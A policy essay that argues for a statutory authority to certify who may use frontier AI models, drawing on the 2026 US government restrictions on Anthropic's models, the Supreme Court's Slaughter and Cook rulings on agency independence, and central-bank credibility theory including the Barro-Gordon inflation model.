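# An independent authority to certify access to AI models: precedents from financial and nuclear regulation

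## Who decides who may use the most capable AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead in building them. Customers rarely hold a copy of a model. The company runs it on its own servers, and customers use it over the internet. The company can therefore choose which customers to serve, and it can cut off all of them within hours.

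Until 2026 the companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their most capable models. Then the US executive branch began to share in these decisions and at times took them over, although Congress had passed no statute for the purpose. This is executive control, in which the president, the White House or officials whom the president can dismiss at will make the decisions. One alternative is a chartered authority, a body that Congress creates by statute, with its own defined purpose, powers, governance and funding. It could use published criteria to certify who may use a powerful model. Its value would depend on its credibility, meaning whether firms, the public and foreign governments could justifiably expect it to apply those criteria under pressure. Regulators of banks, brokers, auditors and nuclear reactors have a mixed record of applying their rules under pressure.

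### Release, access and examination

Public debate about AI models tends to confuse release, access and examination. Release is the decision to offer a model at all, and a government's power to veto that decision is release approval. Access is the decision about who may use the model. Access certification is a formal finding, under published criteria, that a person or organisation may use a given model or capability. Examination is testing by someone outside the company, before launch, to find out what the model can do. An examiner may have no power to block anything.

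Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but raised very different questions about release and access. As Thubron explained in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, which refused risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry or passed them to an older model. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyberdefenders, infrastructure providers and selected researchers. Officials had to ask whether the public should have Fable 5 and who should be in the group given Mythos 5. A test laboratory could provide evidence for both decisions, but its results would not be enough to settle them.

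### From company lists to a government list

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, and the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws worried the government. The same ability helps people repair software, so Anthropic shared the model with cybersecurity partners under the name Project Glasswing. OpenAI set up a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. Large enterprise customers were among those that most often got access, according to Quartz. Each company chose its own partners, and an organisation that neither chose had no outside body to turn to.

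The government's role at this stage was to examine models. The Commerce Department houses a small testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) later that year. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the department's standards institute see major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting.

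On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs the National Security Agency and other departments to build a classified test of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The agency's director would use the test to designate "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which they could select with officials. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. The order states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Fenwick pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release usually follows the partner phase, so it can be delayed by more than 30 days.

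The order therefore covered release, access and examination, but formally required nothing. The purpose it gave for choosing trusted partners was the security of critical infrastructure, but it set no criteria for choosing them.

Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality in that time, and perhaps could not have done so with more. Customers register with an email address and a form that does not ask for citizenship, a commercial VPN disguises location, and any American could forward an answer to a foreigner,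 as the R Street Institute observed in *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so a letter that formally restricted only foreign nationals reversed the release of Fable 5, which had been public for three days.

The government and Anthropic gave very different accounts of why the export controls were imposed. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury secretary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", as quoted in IAPP's *The global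 implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

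It remains unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's finding. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. The dispute was still in the courts in the autumn. By then a split appeals panel had sided with the Pentagon and Anthropic had asked for reconsideration, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Some observers called the June letter retaliation. Rasser's argument does not depend on whether they were right, because without published findings an outsider cannot tell a sound technical judgement from retaliation.

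On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to "entities identified in Annex A" and their foreign employees, as Tech Policy Press quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Roughly 100 organisations gained access this way. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government never published its eligibility criteria, which De Mooy (2026) criticised in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Annex A is the clearest case in 2026 of a government decision purely about access, because an official approved the users of a commercial product by name.

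Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, and Fable 5 came back. (Some accounts count the shutdown as 18 days and others as 19; the dates are June 12 and June 30.)

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26, at the government's request, it began with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made this episode central to its argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's announcement shows that officials asked for the limited preview and the company agreed. It doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, though the letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier gave the company some basis for guessing.

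On July 17 CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that a new government programme called Gold Eagle would decide which partners could use new models. The lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need official approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The denial addresses release more directly than access, although the official may have meant "scope" to cover both. Quartz called Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. Trump's order had provided for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but its stated job was to coordinate the finding and patching of software flaws, and that part of the order gives it no say over who uses a model.

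Officials finished the voluntary review framework by August 1, as the order required, but did not publish it. They previewed it to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House in September asking for it to be published. There is an obvious reason to keep test methods secret, since attackers would like to know them, but it is harder to see why developers should not know in advance whether the process covers their models.

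In September Trump asked the leading AI companies to regulate themselves more under a voluntary safety accord. In November the administration had still not explained how it would oversee compliance, according to *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa* in the Peruvian newspaper Gestión. Such self-regulation concerns how companies run themselves, which is separate from who may use a model.

### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

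CAISI, which has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic for years, might seem a natural starting point for an independent examiner, but its year went badly. In April the White House asked for the resignation of the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started only days earlier. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director lasted a few months.

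News emerged in October of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, carried by CNA. On November 8 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre then had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being near the president could bring it prominence and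 perhaps money.

CAISSI has no legal independence, although the Associated Press describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will, and an informal request was apparently enough to change whom its staff answer to. In US law, an independent agency is a government body whose leaders the law tries to protect from dismissal over policy. It usually does this through for-cause protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for a stated reason, such as misconduct.

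### The legal basis of the June directive

The June 12 letter matters beyond the 18 days it lasted because of the power it relied on. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public rulemaking. The bureau had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

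*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two sources of authority Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, let the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

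To ban foreign users under these rules, the government has to show that an AI model is something the rules cover. They cover "technology", roughly the information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a model's weights fit this definition best. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computers could run a copy of the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect some of Anthropic's foreign engineers and hardly anyone else. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves but did not identify the controlled items for which they supplied necessary information. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source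 code, as controlled technology.

The government must also show that using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the fullest statement of the objection, argues that a user of Fable 5 receives only a reply to a prompt and does not see the weights, architecture or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the rules to remote access, which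 suggests that its members thought the government lacked this power.

The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model amounts to a slow release of its technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do it. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled engineers can, with much labour, reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing that form a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

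Rozenshtein suggested instead that individual outputs might qualify as technology if they contained information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the output. But it fits the June letter poorly, because Lutnick restricted two whole models and did not specify any class of outputs.

Mayer Brown accepted that the finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what Mythos 5 could reportedly do. But the provision concerns a defined set of countries, and the directive applied to every foreign person, including Canadians writing legal software.

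On the published material, the objection looks stronger than the claim, at least for ordinary customers of a hosted model. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the text of the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that it covered all remote use. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, filed a lawsuit that might have settled the matter. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 overnight, and it asked the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to set the directive aside, as NDTV reported in *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party. Legion argued that no statute supported the directive and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political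 weight. Its founder also asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, as Business Standard reported in *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

The court never answered the question because Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government rescinded the directive, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Rescinding the directive ended the shutdown but left the legal theory untested, so a future commerce secretary could try it again on another company.

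### What certifying access would involve

Congress could set up a chartered authority as an independent agency, or it could recognise a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that is funded by an industry and writes and enforces rules for it under a government agency's supervision. One plan for AI would copy FINRA, which does this for American stockbrokers. Whatever form the authority takes, its procedure for certifying access is easier to judge one step at a time.

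Certification starts with criteria, which might cover an applicant's purpose, the security of its systems, its control over its own staff and its record with dangerous tools. Certificates would normally go to organisations, since R Street's point about email addresses and VPNs applies to any scheme that tries to check individuals at the login page. De Mooy has a good answer to officials' frequent objection that published criteria would give away secrets. In export control, the government for decades published the thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, and kept its methods of assessment classified.

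Next, anyone who thinks they meet the criteria can apply. This is the main difference between certification and the lists of 2026. As far as the public record shows, others chose who went on the Glasswing, Daybreak and Annex A lists, and a rural hospital or university laboratory had no published way to join any of them.

The authority then has to decide within a time limit and give its reasons in writing. De Mooy proposes a maximum period for reviewing models, after which the company may release the model by default. A similar default would work badly for users' applications, because a dangerous applicant would gain access whenever the authority fell behind. If the authority misses the deadline, it might be better to send the application to a higher official or a court. Written reasons help rejected applicants fix the problem and let later applicants see whether the authority treats like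 cases alike.

On appeal, someone other than the original decision-maker reviews the decision. Because a trusted user can be hacked or sold, the authority also needs to be able to withdraw access with notice in ordinary cases and suspend it immediately in urgent ones. Rasser's scheme for dangerous models could be used here with little change. It begins with a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and then a written determination within 30 days. The order lapses if the agency misses its deadline.

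Compared with this procedure, Annex A contained little more than a decision. The public saw no criteria, application process, reasons or route of appeal.

None of this guarantees good decisions. The libertarian Cato Institute expects any vetting body to suffer capture, meaning that it serves those it regulates, or a political patron, instead of its legal purpose. Cato still judged the informal system of 2026 to be worse in some ways than formal licensing, because nobody could trace or dispute its decisions, and it asked Congress for a statute. Rasser argues that capture had already happened in June, when one company's unvalidated claim about another's product decided what the whole world could use. That fairly describes how the episode began, even if Amazon turns out to have been right about the jailbreak.

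Groups ranging from the Center for American Progress to Cato agree that Congress should write rules, but the proposals mostly cover models rather than who may use them. Rasser would create a statutory agency to review models, check companies' fixes and accredit outside testers. The Center for American Progress wants a defined process for restricting a model, with disclosure and judicial review. The main bills before Congress are about evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones. De Mooy asks who decides which organisations get access, and calls the approved list the least examined part of the process, but she proposes standards rather than a new body. No proposal published by early December 2026 appears to create an authority that would certify users as well as models. Anyone designing one will have to look outside AI, to fields where regulators already decide who may hold an account at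 a central bank or keep a source of radiation.

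## The 2026 Supreme Court rulings on independent agencies

For about ninety years, Congress typically limited the president's control over a regulator by putting several members in charge, requiring some of them to come from the other party, giving them long terms and letting the president dismiss them only for cause. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended for-cause protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Most similar agencies will probably lose that protection too. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, a different majority let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep theirs. An authority that certified access to AI models would probably fall under the rule for the FTC, so Congress would need other ways to protect it from presidential control.

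### What Humphrey's Executor had allowed

The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The statute lets the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative who disliked the New Deal, without giving any of these reasons. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his back pay.

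In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate, reasoning that the FTC held no executive power. In the Court's view, the commission did "quasi-legislative" work when it filled in the details of a general law and "quasi-judicial" work when it brought and decided cases. The Court concluded that Congress could therefore make the commissioners answer to Congress and the courts instead of the president. Congress had protected railway regulators from removal since 1887, and after 1935 it created dozens of agencies with the same protection. A few agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, had no removal protection in their statutes but stayed independent in practice.

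Since January 2025, President Trump has dismissed dozens of officials covered by such clauses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), including the FTC's last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Trump accused neither of misconduct, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court reinstated her, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court put that order on hold and took the case itself.

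### The argument for presidential control

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, started from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president and requires that person to take care that the laws be faithfully executed. Nobody can do this alone, so Congress creates offices to help. Roberts reasoned that the people who fill them exercise only the president's power. If the president could not dismiss them, they could use that power against the president's wishes, and several people would share the executive power that the Constitution gives to one.

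Roberts found support in a decision by the First Congress in 1789. When it was creating the department of foreign affairs, the House struck out words that said the president could remove the secretary. Supporters of the change feared the words would imply that Congress was granting the president a power they believed he already had. The Court took the same view in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which concerned a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, whom President Wilson had dismissed without the Senate's consent.

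Roberts then replaced the "quasi" categories of 1935 with a simple test. "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties," he wrote, "it exercises executive power". The FTC met the test easily because it writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies, decides cases against them in-house, and sues in federal court for penalties that can run to billions of dollars.

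The argument for presidential control also rests on accountability, which doesn't depend on the debates of 1789. Agencies coerce people, and in a democracy someone whom voters can dismiss should answer for that. If a president shares control of agencies with unelected commissioners, each can blame the other for a failure, and voters can't easily tell who is responsible. Alexander Hamilton made this case in the 1780s, when nearly every state governor could act only with the consent of a council. Roberts also denied that protecting regulators from the president takes them out of politics. He argued that it tends to make them defer to Congress instead, a point he took partly from a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices. Justice Neil Gorsuch added in a concurring opinion that Humphrey was hardly a neutral expert. Humphrey was a former congressman and party loyalist with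 close ties to north-western timber companies, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

This argument is a serious one for AI. Suppose a protected commission certified a company whose staff then used a model to attack hospitals, or refused certificates to engineers who could have stopped the attack. Voters could not remove the commissioners, and a president elected on a promise of a different policy might have to wait years for their terms to end. Decisions about who may use a potential cyberweapon also affect defence and foreign relations, and people expect the president to answer for both.

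But voters can hold a president to account only for what they can see. Annex A's criteria stayed secret, even though the president could dismiss the commerce secretary who approved it. Roberts's reasoning does not justify that secrecy, because a president can have full control of an agency and still publish its criteria.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution mentions removal only in its provisions on impeachment. Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to dismiss officers, and Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" them. In her reading, the House in 1789 decided that the president had a power of removal but never considered whether Congress could limit it.

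Sotomayor accepted that accountability matters, but she thought stability and impartiality were also constitutional values, and she would have let Congress and presidents decide how to balance them. Even under the old rule, a president could usually choose the chair, influence the budget and remove a commissioner who neglected the job. She argued that removing for-cause protection also weakens the other safeguards. A commissioner with a seven-year term serves only as long as the president allows, and a limit on seats per party does little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party. The FTC had two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

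The historical evidence is more mixed than Roberts suggested when he wrote that this was "not a close case". But for anyone drafting a statute, the fact that six justices joined the majority matters more than the strength of its historical argument.

### Why the Federal Reserve is an exception

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. A housing official had accused her of claiming two homes as her principal residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. She denies committing fraud, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026). No president had tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The lower courts let Cook stay in office while she sued, and the Supreme Court left that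 order in place by five votes to four. Roberts again wrote the opinion, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*.

Their constitutional argument rests on the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, and the Second, chartered in 1816. Private shareholders chose most of the banks' directors. The president appointed and could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25. Hamilton, who had urged Congress to create the First Bank, feared that the mere suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. Roberts concluded that the founders had deliberately kept monetary policy, roughly the management of money and credit, out of the president's hands. The Fed is far more powerful than the early banks, but in his view it preserves the same principle in a more complex economy.

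Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the comparison between the Fed and the early banks. He wrote that those banks had no governmental power and did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks. The Fed's designers admired the German Reichsbank and ridiculed American practice. Thomas would let the president dismiss Fed governors at will, although the government had expressly declined to challenge the Fed's protection. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, complained that the Court had answered many hard questions that the lower courts had not yet considered.

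The most telling dissent came from Amy Coney Barrett, because she had joined the majority in *Slaughter*. She saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. *Slaughter* sets a categorical rule for every agency that enforces a congressional mandate against private parties, and the Fed regulates private banks. She asked how history can support both the rule and an exception to it, whether all the Fed's existing regulatory powers are connected to monetary policy, and whether history might justify other exceptions. Sotomayor raised a similar problem from the opposite side. If the founders knew that some government work should be free of political interference, she could not see why only monetary policy should qualify.

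Barrett's charge seems right. The Fed can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, so it would fail the *Slaughter* test if the majority in *Cook* had not exempted it. Kavanaugh defended the exemption by arguing that even brief doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the world economy. That is a good practical reason to protect the Fed, but it does little to justify protecting a new agency whose loss of independence would not move financial markets. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might judge other claims to protection by looking for founding-era equivalents, and it is hard to think of one for an AI regulator.

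*Cook* also gives some idea of how far for-cause protection limits the president where it survives. Roberts rejected both the government's argument that courts could not review the president's reasons at all and Cook's argument that nothing she did before taking office could count as cause. He said courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether it shows real unfitness or merely helps the president obtain a "more congenial" replacement.

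Before dismissing a governor, the president must also give notice and some kind of hearing. At a minimum, the president must explain the evidence and give the governor a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, all of which can be done in writing. The Court held that Trump's social media post saying "Cook must resign, now!!!", with a link to a news article, was not enough. A court can keep a governor in office while the dispute continues. But Trump may try again to dismiss Cook using the proper procedure, and the Court did not decide whether the alleged fraud would be sufficient cause.

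### An AI access commission under the two rulings

Suppose Congress created a commission with the FTC's former structure to certify access to frontier models. It would have five members, at most three from one party, and the president could dismiss them only for cause. The commission would write the criteria, decide on applications, withdraw certificates and fine companies that broke the rules.

The criteria would bind developers and users, and Roberts treated the power to write binding rules as executive. The power over certificates is a little less obviously executive, because he did not discuss licensing and granting a certificate hardly looks like an act "against" anyone. Refusing one does, because it stops a company from using something that its competitors may use. The commission would also reach that decision by applying a statute to the company's case, much as the FTC does in-house.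 Withdrawing a certificate is an even clearer case. On fines, Roberts placed the discretion to seek penalties in court at the very core of executive power.

The president could therefore probably remove the authority's members at will. The Court decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service thinks that similar removal protections at other agencies are now on weak legal ground. Justice Sotomayor expected the president to gain control of dozens of commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

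The commission could survive even if judges struck down its members' protection from removal. In earlier cases the Court removed the unlawful clause and left the agency's powers intact. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* notes that the Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether the FTC's clause can be separated in this way. If judges followed the usual practice, the president would gain the power to decide who may use any frontier model, even if Congress had agreed to create that power only because the president would not control it. Congress could prevent this by providing that the commission's powers lapse if the protection is struck down, but it would then risk having no certifying authority at all.

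Roberts left room for offices that investigate and inform without exercising executive power, so a body that only tested models and reported to Congress could probably have members whom the president couldn't remove at will. An official who answers to the president would then have to turn its findings into binding decisions.

Congress might instead limit the president's power to remove whoever hears appeals against the authority's decisions. The Court left open whether judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, may keep their protection from removal. A similar court could review refusals to grant a certificate. Sotomayor doubted that the majority could justify an exception for these courts, since the majority treats executive agencies' decisions as executive power even when they resemble court rulings. Ordinary federal judges would be a safer choice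 because the Constitution protects their tenure, but few of them know much about AI.

A third possibility is to protect the staff from dismissal. Since 1886 the Court has let Congress restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers, who work under a more senior official. In a 2010 case about the US audit board, it refused to let Congress stack one layer of protection on another. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) warns that *Slaughter* could be used to argue for presidential power over inferior officers and civil servants too. Gorsuch observed that presidents can also reclassify jobs as policy positions, which lose the usual civil service protection. The administration did this to tens of thousands of posts in 2026. A private certifier would raise a different problem, because the Constitution limits the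 power Congress can give to private bodies.

Congress could give certification to the Federal Reserve, whose governors keep their protection from removal, but Roberts warned against this kind of assignment in a footnote to *Cook*. He wrote that the ruling does not suggest Congress could assign the Fed additional regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". The warning is not quite a prohibition, but it closely fits access certification, because deciding whether a university laboratory may use a model that finds software flaws has nothing to do with interest rates.

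Congress could have the Fed certify only banks, on the theory that an AI-assisted attack on banks would disrupt credit. Even that would be open to challenge, given Barrett's doubts about the powers the Fed already has. It could also endanger the Fed's exemption. Sotomayor asked what happens to the exemption if Congress adds functions beyond the Fed's historical ones, and a lawsuit over a refused AI certificate could lead a court to decide that question.

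### What Congress can still use

*Slaughter* removed only one way to limit a president's influence over an agency. The Congressional Research Service lists several others, most of which slow the agency down.

Senate confirmation is the most familiar check. A president who expects a difficult vote may choose a less partisan nominee. But the Senate's influence over the nominee ends with the vote, because the president can dismiss the new member the next day. If the Senate withholds its consent, the seat stays empty.

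A quorum rule bars a commission from acting when too few members are present. The National Transportation Safety Board has one, but many commissions do not. If the law set the AI commission's quorum at four of its five members, a president who dismissed the two members from the other party could not run the commission through the remaining three. The Senate could then refuse to confirm replacements until the president nominated acceptable ones.

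A supermajority rule has a similar effect when all five seats are full. If the president's party holds three seats and a decision needs four votes, at least one member of the other party has to agree. The statute must require four votes rather than four-fifths of the members in office. Under a four-fifths rule, the president could dismiss the two minority members, and the remaining three could pass anything they agreed on.

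These rules can stop a commission from acting but cannot make it act, which is a serious weakness in an authority whose main job is to give permission. A president who wanted to keep new applicants away from a model could dismiss two members and leave the commission without a quorum. Companies with existing certificates would keep their access, but newcomers would be shut out. Congress could require four votes to refuse a certificate and only three to grant one, but dangerous applicants would then get through more often. In an emergency, such as hackers taking over a certified company's account, four commissioners might not agree in time to cut off access, so one official would need the power to suspend it for a few days.

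Procedures required by statute are harder for a president to get around by dismissing commissioners. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules for how agencies work, such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress could write the steps of certification into the statute, including written reasons and review by a court. A president could still fire a commissioner who would not reject a disfavoured company, but the replacement would have to justify a rejection using the criteria and the evidence, and a judge could overturn it if it were not justified.

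However, writing a rule with public comment can easily take a year, by which time a frontier model may have a successor. Judges also tend to defer when officials cite classified threats, which officials would often do in disputes about cyberattacks.

Congress can also give the agency less power in the first place, for example by writing the main criteria into the statute and leaving out the power to approve releases. It has good reason to do so, because powers are hard to take back. In principle Congress can later reclaim them, divide them among agencies or abolish the agency. But Gorsuch described delegation as a ratchet. A simple majority can give a power away, but a president who wants to keep it will veto any bill to take it back, and an override needs two-thirds of both houses.

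A narrow statute would also be safer in court. Gorsuch wants his colleagues to enforce the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give away its power to make laws, and to keep using the major questions doctrine. A bare instruction to certify "trustworthy" users would be easy to challenge under either. But detailed criteria that suit the models of 2026 might miss the dangers of later ones, and only Congress could change them.

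An expiry date in the charter would partly counter the ratchet, because a president who wanted to keep the powers would need a new law. But a useful authority could also expire. Congress let the First Bank's charter lapse in 1811, then chartered the Second Bank in 1816 after severe financial instability.

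## Central banks: the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England

The Federal Reserve's governors are so far the only officials whom the Supreme Court has exempted from its ruling in *Slaughter*. The Court gave historical reasons, but economists have a separate argument against letting politicians set interest rates, and decades of data to test it on. A government can sincerely want low inflation and still fail to convince anyone that it will keep inflation low, so it may do better to let someone else set rates. A government that promises to apply its criteria for access to AI models fairly could have the same trouble being believed.

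### Why governments give up control of interest rates

Central banks influence inflation mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. When they cut it, people and companies borrow and spend more, which creates jobs for a while but tends to push up prices. Much of the benefit depends on inflation being unexpected. If prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper and employers hire more of it. Unexpected inflation also helps the government by reducing the real value of its debts. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, calculated that one percentage point of unexpected inflation took about $10 billion off the real value of the US public debt of 1981. But if workers and lenders expect the inflation, they ask for higher wages and interest, and these benefits disappear.

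In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that this is one case of a general problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A government wants people to expect one policy, but when the time comes to act, it prefers another. For example, a government that wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain might announce that it will never build dams there. People know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood, so they build anyway, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public would gain from letting everyone copy it, but a government that allowed this would soon see fewer inventions.

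In these examples, Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who shares the public's goals, understands the economy and considers the whole future. Even this policymaker gets a worse result than one who must follow a rule, because people act on what they expect later policymakers to do.

### The inflation-bias model

Barro and Gordon worked this out for inflation with a simple formula for society's loss in each period, which can be taken as a year:

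L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive numbers. The term (a/2)π² is the harm from inflation, which grows increasingly fast as inflation rises. The term b(π − πᵉ) is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which reduces the loss.

A policymaker who is free to choose inflation each year must treat πᵉ as fixed, since people have already signed their contracts. With a = 1 and b = 4, a little more inflation adds to the loss at a rate of π and reduces it at a rate of 4, so the policymaker raises inflation until it reaches 4. But the public can do the same calculation and expects 4 from the start, so nobody is surprised, the benefit is zero, and the loss is 4²/2 = 8. If the policymaker could commit to zero inflation and everyone believed it, there would still be no benefit from surprise, but the loss would be zero. Freedom to choose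 therefore leaves society worse off by 8.

Promising zero inflation is not enough to solve the problem. If people believed the promise, the policymaker could still choose inflation of 4, and the loss would be 8 − 16 = −8, a gain. People who understand this temptation won't believe the promise.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice each year | 4 | 4 | 8 |
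| Believed commitment to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breach of a believed commitment | 0 | 4 | −8 |

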